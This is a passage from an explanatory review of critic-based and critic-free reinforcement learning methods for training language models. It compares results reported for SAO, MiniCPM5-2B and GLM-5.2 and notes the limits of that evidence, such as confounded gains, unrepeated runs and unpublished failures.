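SAO's experiments include a simple critic-free baseline, which subtracts the average of the last eight rewards for the same problem. It reached 79.8% on AIME 2025 and 55.3% on BeyondAIME, far below SAO. The model had scored 80.4% and 53.3% before reinforcement learning, so this run hardly improved it, possibly because the eight rewards came from much older versions of the policy. The result is therefore weak evidence against better critic-free methods such as FlashREINFORCE.

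The MiniCPM RL Team trained MiniCPM5-2B, a small language model, by combining GRPO's groups of responses with a critic that assigns credit to individual tokens. The team also used the groups to check the critic throughout training. Some of these checks need almost no extra computation, because the average reward of a group's responses is a Monte Carlo estimate of the value of the prompt alone. The team reports clear gains in several domains, but it also filtered and recalibrated its training data, so the gains can't be attributed to the critic alone.

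### How far the reports reach

According to their papers, SAO and CompactionRL were both used to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Its developers therefore considered a critic worth training at that scale, at least for agents. The published comparisons used models with 30 and 106 billion parameters, so they don't measure the critic's effect on GLM-5.2.

As in most of the smaller experiments, the reported scores don't show how much results would differ if the training were repeated. Developers are also more likely to publish methods that worked, so failed runs with or without a critic may go unreported. DeepSeek-R1, Open-Reasoner-Zero, GLM-5.2 and MiniCPM5-2B are all open models. OpenAI described its use of PPO with a critic for InstructGPT in 2022, but that is poor evidence of how developers train closed models today.
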